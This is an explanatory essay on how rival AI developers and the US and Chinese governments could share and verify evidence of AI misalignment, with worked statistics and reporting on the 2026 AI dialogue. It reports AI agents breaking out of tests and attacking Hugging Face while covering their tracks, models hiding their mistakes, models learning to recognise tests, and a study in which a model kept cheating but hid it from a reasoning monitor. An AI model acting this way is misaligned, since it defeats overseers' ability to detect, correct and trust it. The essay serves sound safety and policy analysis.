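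Whether there is an easy fix depends on what went wrong. If OpenAI's test environment was badly built, the company can isolate its agents better and keep the same model. That takes few resources and gives its competitors very little advantage. But if current training methods produce agents that will break rules to get a high score, better isolation protects only the tests. The company would still have to change the model or restrict its use, and it might fall behind a rival that did neither.

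### When a rival repeats the test

Suppose an American laboratory reports that its model hid evidence of its own mistakes in 60 of 200 test runs. It gives a Chinese laboratory access to the same model, prompts and grader, a program that checks the record of each run for misbehavior. The Chinese laboratory repeats the test and finds the same behavior in 57 of 200 runs.

The repeat shows that the Americans did not invent the result or miscount. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because if the true rate is 30 percent, chance would usually move the result of 200 runs by no more than about 6 percentage points. The two laboratories now share the narrow finding that this grader flags about 30 percent of runs when this model gets these prompts.

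The grader could be wrong in the same way both times. The share of runs that it flags is

flagged = bad runs × chance of catching one + good runs × chance of a false alarm

Suppose it catches 90 percent of the bad runs but also flags 25 percent of the good ones, and that the model really misbehaves in only 7.7 percent of runs. Then

0.077 × 0.9 + 0.923 × 0.25 = 0.30

Both laboratories would report 30 percent when the true figure is about 8 percent. The Chinese staff could discover the error in an afternoon by reading the 60 runs the Americans flagged, since they would find nothing wrong in about 46 of them.

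The second laboratory might not notice a problem with the prompts by reading the runs. The prompts might tell the model to succeed at any cost, or describe a situation so contrived that the model responds as if it were fiction. The misbehaviour is then real but may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Soviet climate modellers had a similar problem with the smoke estimates they borrowed. So the second laboratory learns more with each part of the test it replaces with its own.

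| What the second laboratory uses | What the same result would rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first laboratory's model, prompts and grader | Invention, a miscount or luck | The grader, the prompts, or a fault peculiar to this model |
| The first laboratory's model and prompts, its own grader | Errors peculiar to the first grader | The prompts, or a fault peculiar to this model |
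| The first laboratory's model, its own prompts and grader | A result that depends on the first test | A fault peculiar to this model |
| Its own model, prompts and grader | A fault peculiar to the first model | A weakness that both tests share, such as unrealistic situations |

Two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, tried the third arrangement in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own misalignment tests on the other's released models and published the results. Both companies answer to the American government, so the exercise was easier than one between American and Chinese laboratories would be. It also did not cover unreleased models. Misalignment in those may be more urgent, but the developer controls what another laboratory sees of them.

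If the second laboratory can reach the model only through the first one's servers, it can't be certain that it is testing the right model. The first laboratory could settle this by handing over the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves, but that would give away its product. A third party could instead hold the weights and run both laboratories' tests, though the two laboratories would have to agree on whom to trust.

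A separate model and test would add much more evidence. Suppose the Chinese laboratory starts out thinking two explanations equally likely. Either current training methods tend to produce models that hide their mistakes, or the American test created the result artificially. Repeating the same test would give about 30 percent in both cases, so it would leave the odds where they were. The Chinese laboratory then writes its own test and runs it on its own model. Suppose it has a 70 percent chance of finding the behaviour if the tendency is general, and a 10 percent chance if it is not. If it does find the behaviour, the probability that the tendency is general becomes

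(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875

so it rises from 50 to almost 88 percent. If the laboratory finds nothing, the probability falls to 25 percent. One negative result would therefore be reassuring but would not clear the models, because the second test might simply have missed the behaviour.

The two results would still not be completely independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text, and some also train them on the output of competitors' models. A fault could spread that way. But this is less of a problem than sharing a faulty grader, because both models would really have the fault and both laboratories would need to deal with it.

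### Publishing the uncertainty

A laboratory that finds misalignment should publish how often it happened, under what conditions, and why the true rate might be higher or lower. The nuclear winter scientists lost some credibility by overstating their findings, and AI developers could make the same mistake by announcing that a model "tried to escape" when it did so in 3 percent of runs of one artificial test.

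Reassuring results need the same care. Suppose a laboratory tests an agent 1,000 times and sees no failures. If the agent really failed in 0.3 percent of runs, the chance of a clean record would be

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. So the laboratory can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent, but not that it is zero. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean up to 3,000 failures a day. Sakharov multiplied a tiny risk by a huge population in the same way. A company that prefers to reassure people will mention the 1,000 clean runs, and one that wants regulation will mention the 3,000 failures. A rival government is more likely to believe a report that gives both.

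Candour about uncertainty can also give governments an excuse to wait. The Reagan administration cited scientific uncertainty when it declined to change its nuclear policy. Developers can make that excuse harder to use by saying in advance which result would change their estimate and how long getting it would take. A promise to repeat a test on three other models by March gives officials less room to delay than a general call for more research.

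The superpowers signed the test ban without agreeing on how many people fallout would kill, so rivals may not need to agree on how large a danger is before they act. A joint statement that AI agents from both countries sometimes break out of their test environments would be modest, but each side could confirm it at home.

### Suspicion of propaganda

Rivals will ask what the sender of a warning gains from it. On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips, including chips they rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports the restrictions alongside an interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks. A Chinese official who then received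 an American warning about uncontrollable AI could reasonably suspect another attempt to slow China down.

American officials have similar grounds for doubt. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman says the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Chinese evidence of misalignment in American models would support that position, so Washington would want to know whether Chinese laboratories had tested their own models as hard.

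An admission is usually more credible than an accusation. OpenAI had little to gain from confirming that its agents had attacked another company, although Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. In the same interview, Bessent said people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead. His claim about the models may be accurate, but a Chinese reader has more reason to discount it than OpenAI's admission. Still, an admission can also serve a company's interests, because investors may be impressed by a report that its agents are alarmingly skilled.

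Goure judged Soviet sincerity on nuclear winter by comparing what officials told foreigners with what they said and did at home. Analysts can now apply the same method to the American and Chinese governments. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In the same month, Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, according to 信報財經新聞's Chinese-language report *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Beijing would have more reason to take American warnings seriously if Washington required its own companies to report such incidents.

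This test can also mislead, because a government might hide a real finding from its own citizens to avoid panic or protect a company. A gap between foreign and domestic messages is a reason to ask for the underlying data, but it doesn't show that the warning is false.

### Evidence with a remedy attached

Shared evidence is more likely to change what rivals do if it comes with a remedy that each can verify. The seismologists who went to Kazakhstan offered a way to verify that testing had stopped, whereas Sagan asked for cuts that neither government was ready to make.

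After the Hugging Face attack, an obvious remedy would be a common standard for testing agents that can hack. Developers would run the tests on machines with no route to the internet and store the logs where the agents could not alter them. An inspector could check the isolation without seeing the model's weights. She would set up a server outside the laboratory and ask the staff to run a program on the test machines that tries every available route to it. If her server received anything, the isolation would have failed. A laboratory could pass the inspection and then run its next test on a different network, so she would have to come back unannounced.

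By contrast, the promise that the two presidents reportedly made in Shenzhen about military AI would be very hard to check. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must take part in any major military operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. An officer who accepted every machine recommendation within two seconds would technically be taking part, and satellites and seismometers could not show whether the officer had thought about any of them.

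Governments may therefore agree first on whatever is easiest to check, such as the use of isolated test machines. These machines are useful, but they don't make a model safer once thousands of customers have connected it to their email and bank accounts.

### Fixes that hide the problem

Moving nuclear tests underground ended most of the fallout but not the arms race. AI developers could do something similar if they train a model until it passes a misalignment test. The model may have lost the dangerous tendency, or it may have learned to recognise the test.

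OpenAI researchers found a version of this problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of cheating. The researchers trained one such model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the cheating had nearly stopped.

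Rivals could guard against this by publishing some of their tests and keeping the rest secret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 percent of runs on both sets, and after further training the rate on the published tests falls to 2 percent. If the rate on the secret tests has also fallen to about 2 percent, the training has probably done some good, but if it is still 26 percent, the model has mostly learned to pass the published tests. Each laboratory could write the secret tests for the other, since a rival has a strong incentive to look for faults that the developer would rather not find.

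Unseen tests also have limits. A capable model might recognise almost any test as artificial, and its failure rate would then fall in tests but not in real use. Reports of failures in real use would therefore still be needed after test results improved. Companies have more reason to hide these reports than any other evidence, because they involve customers, lawsuits and sometimes crimes.

### How sharing could backfire

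A rival may decide that the evidence shows only the sender's incompetence. Chinese officials could read the reports on Hugging Face as proof that OpenAI runs careless tests, and conclude that their own companies should catch up while OpenAI repairs the damage. Washington could treat Chinese evidence the same way. To prevent this reaction, the sender would have to show that the fault isn't limited to its own models, which again requires a separate test on the rival's systems.

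Evidence of misalignment can also reveal what a system is able to do. Ash from Castle Bravo exposed part of the bomb's design, and the Hugging Face investigation showed every intelligence service that hundreds of agents could coordinate a break-in and cover their tracks. Full records of the attack might show how to repeat it. If a government learned this from a rival and ordered its own version, the warning would have made the danger worse.

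Some officials draw a different conclusion from the same danger. Bessent thinks an American lead is the best defence against harmful Chinese models, so more alarming evidence would be a reason to go faster. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought this kind of competition complicated any cooperation. In that position, each country can see pausing as giving the other an advantage.

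A lead in AI does not protect the leader from its own models, though it may help against a rival's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading American laboratory. The leader could use its lead to take time to find and repair such faults, but it might not, because the fear of being overtaken that justified the lead would also be a reason not to give any of it up.

The danger of revealing capabilities depends on how much detail the sender shares. A laboratory can tell a rival that its agents broke out of a test, how often this happened and what kind of isolation failed, without sharing the commands the agents used. But each omission makes it harder for the rival to confirm the finding independently. The omissions are probably justified for break-ins and weapons research. If a model flatters its users or hides its mistakes, a rival would learn very little from the full test that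 it could use in an attack, so laboratories should start by sharing evidence of failures like these.

### The US-China dialogue since September 2026

The United States and China now have an official dialogue on AI. Their trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, and Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held a first session on the risks and benefits of AI. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports these details from China's commerce ministry. After Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

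The American and Chinese accounts of the agreement nearly match. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two commitments as the White House fact sheet. The fact sheet adds that both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement kept "artificial intelligence". Neither side had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what it would have to tell the other, a larger gap that Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

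Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested answers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wanted both leaders to be told quickly about anything that affected nuclear command systems.

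These answers would produce very different channels. If the victim of the Hugging Face attack had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have led to a call, but Chan's might not have, because the attack did not shut down a hospital. A low threshold would give each side regular evidence about the other's failures and some practice using the channel. It would also reveal more about capabilities, so governments might prefer a higher threshold. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking, which a channel reserved for disasters would not give them.

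Triolo also said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Even that might not be enough, because a company may not know at first that its own agents were responsible. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. For at least a week after the break-in ended, the US government could not have told anyone whose agents they were. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would have had to decide how to respond before anyone could honestly explain what had happened.

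Even a prompt explanation might not convince the other side. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but he says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The call would be more believable if it came before the victim had noticed anything and gave the addresses of the machines involved, so the victim could block them. It would also help if the intrusion stopped when the caller said it would.

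In November the two sides seemed ready to exchange something more useful, their best practices for testing advanced models before release. Bessent said on the 10th that he expected this exchange, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It would be close to the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues recommended. If the two countries also exchanged the tests themselves, each could run the other's on its own models and keep the results private until it was ready to discuss them.

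The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced several statements but no published text on testing. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced the next day was not in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The understanding Bessent announced covers many more operations, but so far only the US side has described it.

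Trump went further on 20 November and told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He had resisted new guardrails since before the September summit. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The change could reflect new evidence about the technology, but it also came while technical outages at home were putting Trump under pressure and after voters from both parties had opposed unlimited building of data centres. As with Kennedy and fallout, historians would need his private papers to tell how much each mattered.

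The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report published beforehand. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report from the beginning of December, reviews relations since Shenzhen but doesn't mention the session or any result from it. It describes new quarrels, in which the American government had warned its companies about growing risks in China and Beijing had called the limits on rented chips "economic coercion".

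Bessent and He run the dialogue through the same channel as their trade talks. That gives it the attention of two powerful officials, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could stop it, much as the shooting down of an American spy plane wrecked the 1960 test-ban summit. Triolo thought the incident channel would need its own technical staff. If engineers on both sides were already exchanging test methods and reporting minor incidents, they might be able to continue while their governments argued.

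None of the announcements so far contains a misalignment finding that both governments accept. The first such finding could be small. The two countries could choose a test of whether agents stay inside their assigned network, have a laboratory in each country run it on its own models, and publish both failure rates on the same day. Trump and Xi, who were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, could agree to such a test without giving up any chips or models.
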